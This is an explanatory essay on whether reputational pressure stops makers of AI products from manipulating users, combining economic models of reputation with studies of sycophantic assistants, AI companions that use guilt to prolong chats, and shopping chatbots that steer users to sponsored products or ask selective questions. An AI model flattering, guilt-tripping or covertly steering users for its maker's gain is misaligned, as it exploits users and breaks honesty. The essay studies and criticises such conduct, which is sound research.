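# When reputation deters manipulation by AI products, and when it fails

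## What manipulation by an AI product is, and how reputation is supposed to stop it

Reputational discipline is the deterrent a firm faces when it expects to lose business if its misconduct becomes known. Economists have studied it in markets such as car repair and medicine, where the seller knows more than the buyer. Makers of AI products also know more than their customers. A chatbot may talk with a user every day, and it can flatter that user, make it awkward to leave, or recommend the purchase that earns its maker the most. A maker that expects to lose customers over such conduct has a reason to prevent it. The strength of that reason depends largely on what customers notice, whom they tell and where else they can go.

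### Manipulation, persuasion and error

Manipulation by an AI product is influence that exploits a user's weakness or ignorance to benefit the product's maker, and that the user would reject if they understood it. Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. Each leaves out some cases. Defining it as hidden influence covers subliminal advertising but not guilt trips, which people usually notice, and defining it as trickery does not easily cover nagging. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that a manipulator either deceives people or plays on some supposed weakness of theirs. The definition used here is close to Rudinow's but adds that the maker benefits and that the user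 would object.

Trickery is less likely than pressure to damage a product's reputation. People can feel pressure while it is happening, but when a trick works, they don't notice it and so don't complain.

Honest persuasion, like manipulation, changes minds and may make money for the persuader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence without hiding the goal, so that it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes much the same distinction. Error also differs from manipulation. A model that gets a date wrong misleads the user, but its maker gains nothing from the mistake. A rough test for manipulation is whether the maker would lose income by correcting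 the behavior, beyond the cost of the repair itself. The test applies even if nobody at the firm intended the manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever a product tries to subvert someone's judgment, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. In their nine experiments, with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Customers mostly react to outcomes, so a product could attempt a good deal of manipulation before anyone had a grievance.

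With a general assistant such as ChatGPT, the standard worry is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the evidence warrants. Suppose someone asks about a plan to open a café. If the assistant argues against the lease by comparing local rents, it is persuading them. If it adds up the rent wrongly, it is making an error. If it calls a weak plan brilliant because its training favoured answers that users like and return for, it is manipulating them, at least if they wanted an honest opinion. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) traces sycophancy to this kind of training on consumer preferences.

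An AI companion is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant, such as Replika, Character.ai or Chai. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion used one of six tactics to prolong the chat, including guilt ("You're leaving already?") and hints of something the user would miss. The users were simulated and the chats were short, so the figure may not hold for someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. But in further experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. A companion isn't manipulating the user if it says it liked the conversation and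 will be there tomorrow, or if it fails to recognise a goodbye by mistake.

The best evidence on shopping assistants comes from an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They randomly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 people choose a book to receive. When participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about the rate expected by chance. When they used a chatbot instructed to push the sponsored books, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four of those participants reported noticing any bias.

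The researchers then told the readers which books were sponsored and again offered them a dollar in place of their book. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, from roughly a third. Most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it, which is some evidence against calling every case in the experiment manipulation. But the dollar offer is a crude test, because a reader can like a book well enough to keep it and still resent being steered to it, and none of the readers learned which book an impartial assistant would have found.

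An assistant can also steer a user without saying anything false. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (*Selective Elicitation*, 2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks about the attribute on which a favoured product excels but never about the one the user cares about more. The user answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from the answers, but the user ends up with a worse product. The test used synthetic shoppers, so it shows that the method can work but not how often anyone uses it. A transcript alone would not show whether the assistant asked the wrong question deliberately or by accident.

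### How the products earn money

A general assistant can earn several kinds of income at once. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that advertising revenue in ChatGPT reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. OpenAI also sells consumer subscriptions, sells to businesses and charges developers by usage. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users.

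Subscriptions pay the maker for every month a user stays. This rewards usefulness, but it equally rewards flattery, emotional attachment and a cancellation page that is hard to find. Under a flat fee, each extra message adds to the maker's computing bill without adding revenue, so long conversations benefit the maker only if the habit of talking makes the user renew.

Advertising earns more from longer visits, which have room for more advertisements, and from influence over decisions. OpenAI tells prospective advertisers that people come to ChatGPT when they are choosing software or planning a renovation, which is when a slanted answer would be worth most to a seller. Companies are under considerable pressure to use these moments. Salvi and colleagues point out that models are expensive to run, that usage has outpaced revenue, and that companies which once called chat advertising a "last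 resort" now experiment with it. Companion apps combine advertising with subscriptions and in-app purchases, and De Freitas and colleagues observe that all three benefit from longer engagement.

Commissions tie the maker's income to a particular choice. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a retail platform that hosts two products and earns a commission when either sells. Its AI assistant can also see a third product, sold elsewhere, but the platform earns no commission if the assistant truthfully recommends it. By contrast, the assistant in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) has no reason to favour any one merchant, so it can show alternatives or tell a customer that nothing on offer fits. Selling advertisements gives the maker of such an assistant a new reason to bias its answers, though it does not by itself bias them.

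### What users can judge

Customers can punish a bad product only if they can recognise it. Nelson (1970), in *Information and consumer behavior*, distinguished qualities that a buyer can check before purchase from qualities that show only afterwards. The first kind matters most in search goods, such as clothes, and the second in experience goods, such as wine. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge even after purchase. In one of their examples, patients who have their appendix removed cannot tell whether it was diseased, because they recover either way. Car repair is another common example. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, explain that a driver knows the car runs again but not whether the mechanic replaced more parts than necessary.

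An AI product's price and speed are search qualities, which a free trial reveals. Programs and recipes are experience goods, because the user finds out whether they work by trying them. Much of the advice people seek is a credence good, such as advice on whether a symptom is harmless, whether a contract protects them, or whether a manuscript deserves the praise it got. A reader can judge a book from the shopping experiment after a few chapters, but the recommendation remains a credence good because the reader never sees the better book that the chatbot passed over. Emotional support may be the hardest case, because a user knows at once whether an evening with an AI companion was pleasant but may not know for years whether many such evenings were good for them.

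Whether reputation works seems to depend heavily on the kind of good. Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market for credence goods with 936 participants. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect on market efficiency, but making sellers liable for inadequate quality had a crucial effect. They also discuss an earlier experiment on experience goods, in which Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that reputation did help. Buyers in the credence goods market knew only their own history with a seller. Public reviews might therefore have a different effect, although they can only report what some buyer has found out.

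### The chain from harm to restraint

A seller's reputation is what buyers expect of its future conduct, based on its past conduct. For reputation to restrain a firm, several things have to happen in order. Suppose an assistant steers people to an overpriced laptop for the commission. A customer, or a journalist or researcher testing the assistant, has to notice that the laptop was a poor buy. That person then has to attribute the bad purchase to the assistant rather than to bad luck or haste. They also have to tell others, because a firm with a billion customers loses very little when one leaves quietly. Enough users then have to leave, which they can do only if they have a better alternative. Finally, the firm has to foresee all this and value the lost business more than the commissions.

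The deterrent fails if even one step fails, such as when everybody has heard about a scandal but no user can leave, or when users could easily switch but nobody has noticed the harm. Even if every step sometimes works, the firm may rarely lose business. If noticing, tracing, telling and leaving each had an even chance of following from the step before, only one case in sixteen would cost the firm any appreciable business, and honesty would pay only if the loss in that one case outweighed the gains from all sixteen.

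### Two starting positions

An old view holds that reputation usually works well enough. Adam Smith told his students that someone who makes twenty contracts a day cannot gain as much by cheating his neighbours as "the very appearance of a cheat would make him lose." Milton Friedman argued on television in 1980 that the market itself protects consumers, so they do not need restrictive rules. More recently, the legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz argued that good reputational information reduces the need for regulation and lawsuits. Arbel (2019) collects these statements in *Reputation Failure* to dispute them, mainly because people who write reviews do the work while others get the benefit.

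On this view law adds little, because sellers who cheat lose business anyway. In its favour, customers can punish conduct that no legislator foresaw, and they need not first agree on a definition of manipulation, which would be a serious obstacle for a regulator. Repeated dealing, which Smith relied on, is also common in AI, where a user may consult the same assistant many times a day. It is less clear whether chatbot users can recognise "the appearance of a cheat" as readily as Smith's neighbours could.

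Hanson and Kysar (1999) argue in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* that competition, which on Smith's view protects the customer, drives firms to exploit customers' biases. They were writing about manufacturers who play down the dangers of their products, but the argument is general. People misjudge things in predictable ways, and whoever controls the presentation of a product can use those misjudgments to make it look safer or better than it is, so buyers will pay more for it. A firm that declines to do this earns less than its rivals and eventually falls behind. The firms that remain exploit their customers' biases, even if nobody in them has studied psychology. The argument fits chatbots rather well, since a firm that keeps whichever version users rate highest can end up with one that flatters them, without anyone choosing that result.

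Akerlof and Shiller reach a similar conclusion in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) from the economic concept of equilibrium, a state in which nobody has left an opportunity for profit unused. Akerlof explained in an interview with the IMF (2015) that if human weakness offers such an opportunity, some business will take it. He gave the example of the credit rating agencies, which had spent almost a century earning trust. Then competition in finance changed their incentives, so that an agency that gave low ratings lost business. The agencies systematically overrated mortgage securities, while investors went on relying on their ratings. The agencies' good reputation made the inflated ratings worth buying and did not deter the agencies from issuing them.

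The example is open to challenge. Econlib's *Phools and Their Money*, a sceptical review of the book, notes that many banks that created mortgage securities also kept them, which looks more like self-deception than a swindle, and that regulators had given the agencies their central role. If so, the episode may be weaker evidence about free markets than about customers who could not easily take their business elsewhere. Hanson and Kysar's argument also has a gap. A firm that exploits its customers and then loses them does not survive, so the argument holds only if customers fail to learn, or learn and stay.

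The two sides therefore differ largely over how fast customers learn. *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, summarises a model of this learning by Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi and two colleagues. In the model, a platform can tell from its data which products will attract a consumer regardless of quality, while the consumer discovers a product's quality only by using it. Manipulation is profitable when the attraction lasts, but not when consumers learn quickly, so Smith and Akerlof could both be right about different products. Makhdoumi adds that once a consumer has seen that one product is bad, the platform can promote another, which favours Akerlof's view.

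## How much future business must be at stake for honesty to pay

A firm that manipulates its users earns a little more from each of them now but risks losing some of them later. Whether manipulation is profitable depends on five quantities, which we can compare with simple algebra.

### The deterrence condition

Let m be the firm's monthly profit on a user it treats honestly. A dollar of profit due next month is worth less than a dollar today, because money earns interest and because the user may drift away or the firm may close in the meantime. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of that later dollar, so it lies between zero and one. An honest firm can expect m from a user this month, an amount worth δm next month, δ²m the month after, and so on without end. The sum of the series is

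m / (1 − δ).

Suppose instead that the firm manipulates every month and earns an extra g per user by doing so. Each month there is a chance p that the manipulation comes to light, which means that somebody notices the harm, traces it to the product and tells others. When that happens, a share s of the users leave for good. On average the firm loses a fraction ps of its users each month and keeps 1 − ps. If V is the value of a user to this firm, then V equals this month's income plus the discounted value of being in the same position next month with the users who remain:

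V = (m + g) + δ(1 − ps)V, and therefore V = (m + g) / (1 − δ(1 − ps)).

Honesty pays if m/(1 − δ) is at least as large as V. Multiplying out gives m(1 − δ + δps) ≥ (m + g)(1 − δ). The amount m(1 − δ) stands on both sides, and removing it leaves δpsm ≥ g(1 − δ), or

g ≤ p × s × m × δ/(1 − δ).

This is the deterrence condition. On the right, m × δ/(1 − δ) is the value today of all the honest profit a user will bring from next month on, and ps is the fraction of it the firm can expect to lose by manipulating this month. The same inequality determines whether a single month of manipulation is profitable, so a firm cannot get around the condition by manipulating briefly and then stopping.

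The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any actual firm.

| Case | p | s | m | δ | Largest g that reputation deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.05 | 0.2 | $10 | 0.98 | $4.90 |
| The firm discounts the future more heavily | 0.05 | 0.2 | $10 | 0.90 | $0.90 |
| Exposure is ten times as likely | 0.5 | 0.2 | $10 | 0.98 | $49 |
| Everybody finds out and leaves | 1 | 1 | $10 | 0.98 | $490 |

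In the base case, an honestly treated user is worth $500. A firm that manipulates users for an extra $4.90 a month collects $14.90 a month from each remaining user but loses 1% of them each month, so a user is still worth $500 to it. If manipulation earns any more than that, it is more profitable than honesty. For instance, an assistant that steers each user to one bad purchase a year for a $60 commission earns an extra $5 a month per user, so reputation alone would narrowly fail to stop it.

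The threshold rises in proportion to p, s and m, so doubling the chance of exposure has the same effect as doubling the profit margin. It is much more sensitive to δ when δ is near one, and moving δ from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the threshold, to $9.90. With a monthly δ of 0.98, a dollar due in a year is worth 78 cents today. With a δ of 0.90, which would suit a firm that doubts it will still be in business by then, it is worth 28 cents.

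### Where the algebra could mislead

The most important assumption is that the firm loses a fixed share of its users when it is exposed, however bad its conduct was. Oddly, this implies that reputation stops small abuses but not large ones. A worse abuse is probably easier to notice and makes more people angry, so p and s should rise with g. If ps rises in exact proportion to g, then g cancels out of the condition, and reputation deters either every manipulation or none. If ps rises faster than that, reputation stops large abuses but not small ones. Suppose ps grows with the square of g and equals the base figure of 0.01 when g is $4.90. A manipulation worth $10 a month would then cost the firm about $20 in expected business, while one worth $1 would cost about 20 cents, so the firm would avoid the first and practise the second. A faster rise seems closer to how people treat companies, and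 it suggests that small, steady forms of manipulation are the ones to worry about.

The derivation also assumes that a fifth of the remaining users leave at every exposure, even if they have already stayed through three. This is doubtful, because the people who stay after a scandal are presumably those who mind least or find it hardest to leave. If only the first exposure drives anyone away, a firm that never stops manipulating loses at most a fifth of its users. After that exposure, it can keep manipulating the remaining users without losing more of them, so the threshold in the base case falls from $4.90 to about $1.66.

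The condition also omits factors that favour honesty. It counts only existing users, but honesty can attract new ones. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) studies markets in which buyers judge quality imperfectly even after use. It finds that good firms lose fewer customers to dissatisfaction and gain more through word of mouth. A growing firm therefore stands to lose future users as well as present ones. If honest service would make the user base grow by 1% a month, and losing a user also means losing the later growth that user would have brought, the base threshold rises to about $9.70.

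The condition also deliberately leaves out the law and any motive the firm has besides money, to isolate what reputation can do on its own. It counts the loss as starting in the month after exposure, so it does not account for harms that take years to show.

### Why an honest seller must earn a premium

If m is zero, the right side of the condition is also zero, so any manipulation pays. A firm that breaks even on honest service loses no profit when its customers leave. Klein and Leffler (1981) made this point central to their account of reputation in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*.

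They deliberately chose assumptions that favor reputation. No court in their market enforces promises about quality, but buyers share information freely. If a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period, and from then on they buy from it only goods whose quality they can check beforehand. In the deterrence condition, p and s therefore both equal one. Reputation still fails if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of producing good quality. At that price, a firm that keeps supplying good quality only covers its costs, but it can make a one-time profit by secretly supplying poor quality, so it would cheat. Buyers anticipate this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality they can verify. As a result, no one is actually cheated, but the better product isn't available.

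Similarly, people who think an AI assistant would slant its recommendations for money might still use it for programs and recipes, which they can test, but go elsewhere for advice they cannot check.

A price above cost gives the seller something to lose by being dishonest. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay. Adam Smith described the same idea in 1776, when he observed that goldsmiths earn more than other workers of equal skill because people entrust them with precious metals.

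A large enough price premium favours honesty, even though it also makes cheating more profitable, because an honest firm collects it in every period and a cheat only once. The exception is a firm that can expand its sales enormously before customers find out it is cheating. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at an interest rate of 5%, the extra output would have to be more than 20 times what the firm would otherwise produce. They regard that as rare because production costs rise steeply with output. A software maker can expand faster than a factory, but it would still have to find that many new users before the news spread.

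*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) gives a formula for the premium. The price of a good product must equal its cost plus r times the amount the seller could save by cutting quality to the minimum, where r is the interest rate for one period. At a monthly interest rate of 2%, a seller that could save $5 a month needs a premium of ten cents. The formula is the deterrence condition with g as the saving, m as the premium, and p and s set to one, because δ/(1 − δ) equals 1/r.

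The ten-cent premium is enough only if buyers find out at once. In his working version, Shapiro also considered attributes that are hard to detect after purchase, such as safety features. If buyers learn the true quality in only one period out of twenty, the premium is twenty times as large, so the same seller needs $2. Slow detection and infrequent purchases raise the premium similarly. The base case above is even more demanding, because four in five users stay even after they find out. In that case, a firm needs about $2.04 of monthly profit per user for every dollar a month it could make by manipulating.

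In Shapiro's model, the premium exactly repays a seller's early losses, so it isn't a monopoly profit. A new seller has no reputation and must at first supply good quality at the price of the worst. Klein and Leffler reach a similar result. In their model the premium attracts rivals, but they cannot undercut it because buyers would take a lower price as a sign of poor quality. They compete instead by spending money on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as a logo, a lavish shopfront or advertising. These investments work like collateral on a loan. Buyers learn little about the product from an expensive campaign, but they can infer that the firm expects to be around long enough to earn the money back.

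People choosing a free chatbot probably don't reason like this. Someone who sees two similar assistants, one free and the other $20 a month, may well take the free one without asking how its maker expects to make money. If most users do that, price competition can reduce the profit margin that gives makers a reason to stay honest.

In calculating the margin m, Klein and Leffler count only costs that the firm could recover by closing down. The money spent on training a model is gone, so whatever a user pays beyond the cost of running the service counts towards m, even if the company as a whole reports a loss. A maker that has spent heavily on a model no one else would buy has therefore put up a kind of bond. Its data centres count for less because it could rent them to somebody else. The bond also stops deterring manipulation if the maker can go on using the model under another brand. Klein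 and Leffler rule out such fresh starts, but they are central to the model of AI agents in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026).

### Buyers who do not know what kind of firm they face

A premium cannot keep a seller honest if everyone knows when the seller will stop trading. In the last month, the seller has no future business to lose, so it will cheat, and buyers will expect that. The seller then has no future business to protect in the month before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

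The economist Reinhard Selten had found the same unravelling in a story about a chain store. The chain has branches in a number of towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war would hurt both sides, so the chain's only reason to fight is to scare off later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals, so the chain would give way. Fighting in the town before would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. If everybody reasons perfectly, the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because hardly anyone believes that a real chain would behave like that, or that the hundredth rival would open a shop after seeing ninety-nine price wars.

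*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) removes the paradox by making the rivals slightly unsure of the chain's motives. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain, which doesn't, then has a reason to imitate one that does, because giving way even once would reveal that it is ordinary. In the paper's worked example, a rival gains half a unit by opening unopposed and loses half a unit in a price war. With those payoffs, the rivals stay away until only three towns are left, whether the chain began with ten towns or a thousand.

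Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, independently developed the idea and explained why such a small doubt has such a large effect. If rivals are certain of the chain's motives, even a long run of price wars will not change their forecast, but if they are slightly unsure, they can treat its past conduct as evidence. Milgrom and Roberts accordingly define a reputation as the beliefs others hold about a player's unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. They also found that a firm will pay more for a reputation when it has longer to use it and discounts the future less, which is consistent with the role of δ in the deterrence condition.

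The same argument works for reputations other than toughness. Suppose the unusual type is a maker that would never manipulate its users, whatever the profit. If users think their assistant might come from such a maker, even if they don't think it likely, an ordinary maker can gain by behaving like one.

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives the most general result of this kind. In its model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and can see all earlier play. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is a type that always takes the action an ordinary player would most like to commit to. Then an ordinary player who is patient enough earns nearly as much as if it could make that commitment.

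The proof in *Lecture 9* of an MIT course on game theory (Wolitzky, 2024) works by counting how often honest treatment can surprise users. Suppose users trust an assistant whenever they think it at least 80% likely to treat them honestly this month. If they think honest treatment is less likely than that but receive it anyway, the probability they assign to its maker being the incorruptible type grows by a factor of at least 1/0.8, or 1.25. Since a probability cannot exceed one, one that starts at 1% can grow this much at most 20 times, so a firm that is always honest faces at most 20 months of distrust. Starting at 0.1% adds only ten months to that limit.

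How much the firm loses in those months depends on how patient it is. If it earns nothing while users distrust it, and all the doubtful months come at the beginning, which is the worst case, the guarantee is about 67% of what a fully trusted firm would earn when δ is 0.98, but only 12% when δ is 0.90. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) adds that the guarantee can fail altogether if the relationship is likely to end before the doubts have run out.

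Chatbot users come back every day, so they are not strictly opponents who play once. This probably does little harm to the argument, since one user among a billion cannot hope to influence the maker and may as well do what seems best today. A greater problem is that users do not see the firm's full history, only some of their own conversations and a few news stories. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when outsiders cannot distinguish between different strategies. Users may be unable to tell a slanted recommendation from an impartial one, and then the firm can acquire a reputation only for giving answers that look impartial. The theorem also guarantees a level of profit, not honest conduct. A firm could secure that profit by being honest every month, but it may earn more by cheating occasionally.

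### Why such reputations fade

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under fairly general conditions a firm cannot keep a reputation for honesty for ever if honesty goes against its immediate interest. They assumed that buyers see only noisy signals of the firm's conduct, so an honest firm sometimes looks bad and a dishonest one sometimes looks good, but that buyers could tell them apart from a long enough record. If the firm would rather cheat whenever it could do so without consequences, buyers eventually learn, with probability one, that it is not incorruptible, although its reputation can last a long time before they do.

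The better a firm's reputation, the less a single lapse damages it, because users who trust the firm attribute suspicious incidents to error. Suppose that in any month an honest assistant has a 2% chance of producing an incident that looks like manipulation, and a manipulative one has a 5% chance. Users who think it 50% likely that the firm is honest will lower that to 29% after an incident, while users who are 99% sure will lower it only to 97.5%. A firm that notices this will begin to allow itself lapses. Each one does very little damage, but as they accumulate, users learn what sort of firm they are dealing with.

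In the deterrence condition, s therefore shrinks as trust grows. Suppose the fall in trust from 50% to 29% drives away a fifth of users, as in the base case, and departures are proportional to the loss of trust. At a firm that starts with 99% trust, the same incident would drive away fewer than 2% of users, and the threshold would fall from $4.90 to about 33 cents. The most trusted maker would then have the least to lose from a single incident.

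This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg, who measured a firm's profit from the day it opened. With δ at 0.98, nearly two thirds of that value comes from the first 50 months, so a firm can do very well overall even if its reputation collapses later. Customers who come late lose out, and Cripps and colleagues note that buyers may therefore care how early they buy.

The result depends on the noise. If buyers saw the firm's conduct perfectly, one lapse would give it away, and the fear of that could keep it honest indefinitely. The strength of the evidence therefore matters. An odd recommendation is ambiguous, since an honest assistant might have made it, but a leaked instruction to push sponsored products is close to proof. Wolitzky's *Lecture 10* (2024) describes a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn in which such conclusive bad news arrives at random and only affects low-quality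 firms. In that model the incentives are reversed. Firms with a good reputation keep investing in quality because they have the most to lose, while those with a poor one stop trying. So a single leaked document might do more to discipline a trusted maker than many ambiguous transcripts.

### A product that changes every few months

The theorem of Cripps and colleagues describes what happens eventually, but not how long it takes. It also assumes that buyers face the same firm, of the same fixed type, throughout. But makers of AI products replace their models every few months, so a user who has learned to trust one version cannot be sure that the next will behave the same way.

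That uncertainty can help keep the maker honest, because it has to earn its users' trust again. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some process that keeps renewing buyers' doubts about the firm. In the example, suppose users think an update has a 20% chance of bringing a new policy, which is as likely to be manipulative as honest. Users who were 99% sure the policy was honest are now 89% sure. A suspicious incident after the update would lower their confidence to 77%, compared with 97.5% if it had happened before the update. On the same assumption about departures, the threshold rises back from 33 cents to about $2.84.

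Too much change in ownership removes a firm's reason to protect its reputation. In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001), competent firms make an effort to distinguish themselves from inept ones, which cannot produce good quality however hard they try. This fits AI rather well, since a company's product may flatter users because the company does not know how to train the habit out. In Wolitzky's version, there is a fixed chance in each period that a new owner, competent or inept, takes over without buyers noticing. If that chance is zero, steady effort cannot last, because a firm with a long good record eventually relies on that record and stops trying. If it is one, a competent firm makes no effort, because buyers cannot use its record to predict who will run it next. Anywhere in between, effort can last if it costs the firm little enough, but this isn't guaranteed.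 If buyers expect no effort, they will pay nothing for it, and firms will make none.

An AI product's place on this scale depends on whether users trust the version or the company. Trust in a version hardly has time to form. In the earlier calculation, users might doubt an honest firm for 20 months, and a version that lasts four months is replaced well before then. Trust in the company can build up across versions, but then a routine update renews little doubt, and the slow fading resumes. Larger events, such as a new owner or a decision to sell advertising, give users more reason to reconsider.

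Updates can also help people forget. Wolitzky describes a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which buyers see only a limited number of past periods. After cheating, a firm gradually rebuilds trust, then cheats again as soon as its visible record is clean, and this cycle repeats forever. Something similar could happen if reviewers test only the current AI model and treat complaints about its predecessor as out of date. Unlike the firms in these economic models, the AI's maker also decides when the next version comes out, and it could release one soon after a scandal.

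## How long users take to find out

In the deterrence condition, p is the chance per month that manipulation is exposed. If no journalist or researcher is investigating, p depends on what users learn from their own use of the product. Users notice some kinds of manipulation within days and others only after years, and the maker can often choose which kind to use.

### A product that hides its faults for a while

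*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of learning. The derivations are in their earlier working paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023). A platform carries several products, each either good or worthless, and offers the user one at a time, at a price. The user learns about a product only by buying it. A worthless product eventually produces bad news, meaning an experience that proves it worthless, and a good product never does. But some worthless products are "glossy", meaning that their bad news is delayed for a time because they look attractive or their drawbacks appear only later.

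The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, and after that bad news arrives at a rate γ. A rate of 1/12 per month means an average wait of 12 months. Users know that glossy products exist and how common they are, and they update their opinions correctly, but they cannot tell which products are glossy. The platform can, because it has data on what similar customers bought, browsed and reviewed. Only worthless products are glossy in this model, so the platform also knows that these products are worthless. Users' only mistake is not realising that the platform can tell which products are glossy, so they infer nothing from what it offers them.

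### A worked example

Suppose the gloss lasts 12 months on average (ρ = 1/12) and bad news then takes another month (γ = 1). Someone who uses the product constantly will need 1/ρ + 1/γ = 12 + 1 = 13 months on average to find out. The chance that a user still has not found out after t months is

(γe^(−ρt) − ρe^(−γt)) / (γ − ρ).

At these rates, 3% of users find out within a month, 15% within three months, 60% within a year and 85% within two years.

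In the meantime, users' opinion of the product improves. Suppose a user initially thinks the product is 50% likely to be good and knows that half of all worthless products are glossy. After three months without bad news, this user is 69% confident that it is good, and after a year, 83%. The user calculates correctly but assumes the product was picked at random, when the platform picked it because it was glossy. In the model, the platform can charge whatever the user believes the product is worth, so if a good product is worth a dollar, the price of this worthless one rises from 50 cents to 83 cents.

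Both stages advance only while the person is using the product, so someone who uses it a quarter of the time needs 52 months. This is a reason to expect users to take longer to find out about manipulation in holiday planning than in programming help, since they ask for help with holidays less often.

When each user learns alone, p becomes the chance that a given user finds out, and s the chance that the user then leaves. Suppose everyone who finds out leaves, and keep the earlier figures of $10 a month in honest profit and a δ of 0.98. Reputation then deters any manipulation worth less than about $36 a month per user. But users are very unlikely to discover a trick at first, and become more likely to as its initial appeal fades. A maker that switches to a new trick every month therefore loses only 3% of its users a month, and the threshold drops to about $15. The platform in the model has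 no motive to switch, because users will pay more each month for a product that hasn't disappointed them, but a maker that charges a flat subscription price for its assistant doesn't have that reason to keep using the same trick.

### Why the life of the gloss matters

Whether the platform's knowledge hurts users depends on which product it would rather sell. In the example, a product without gloss that users give a 50% chance of being good is actually good two times out of three. But if it is bad, users find out in about a month. After three months, 32% of the people who bought such products have found theirs worthless, compared with 15% of those who bought glossy ones. The glossy product is safer to sell for about six months and riskier after that, so an impatient platform would choose it and a very patient one would avoid it.

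If the gloss lasts only a month on average, 80% of the buyers of a glossy product find out within three months. That is too soon for selling it to be profitable, so even a platform without scruples uses its data to keep users away from it. The paper's first result is that when gloss is short-lived, the platform's superior knowledge raises its profits and also makes users better off.

The second result covers long-lasting gloss. The platform's profits still rise, but users end up worse off than if the platform had known nothing, and they lose more than it gains. Glossy products displace others that might have been good, and users keep buying them at a rising price. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any discount rate, sufficiently durable gloss produces this outcome. They do not estimate how durable real gloss is.

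The third result is that a wider range of products makes the harm worse when gloss is long-lived. To manipulate, the platform needs a glossy product that users rate about as highly as the alternatives. If a quarter of all products are glossy, a platform with three products has a 58% chance of holding at least one, and a platform with ten has a 94% chance. The proof requires that users start with similar opinions of all the products and that the range is already fairly large. A wider range can hurt users here because the platform chooses for them, whereas it normally cannot hurt buyers who choose for themselves. This is a concern for shopping assistants, which can draw on almost everything for sale.

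When bad news about a product does arrive, the platform offers the user another product and keeps the customer. Users in the model learn only about products, not about the platform, so s is zero in the deterrence condition. That is surely too pessimistic for a user who has had five bad products from the same platform, though perhaps not for a user who has had only one.

### What suspicion changes

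The harm depends on users not realising how much the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues note in the working paper that if users did realise, they could treat any offer other than the product they already rated highest as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could not use its information. This would protect users from long-lived gloss, but they would no longer benefit from being steered away from short-lived gloss. Users would also need their own ranking of the products, which someone who asks an assistant which of forty dishwashers to buy usually doesn't have.

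Experiments suggest that suspicion helps most when it is specific. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that named the chatbot's manipulative tactics as they occurred, highlighted the wording and explained what hidden incentive it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface. In a pilot interview, one participant described feeling that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how." The researchers had built both the chatbot and the warnings, so they knew what to look for. Ordinary users don't have help from someone with that knowledge.

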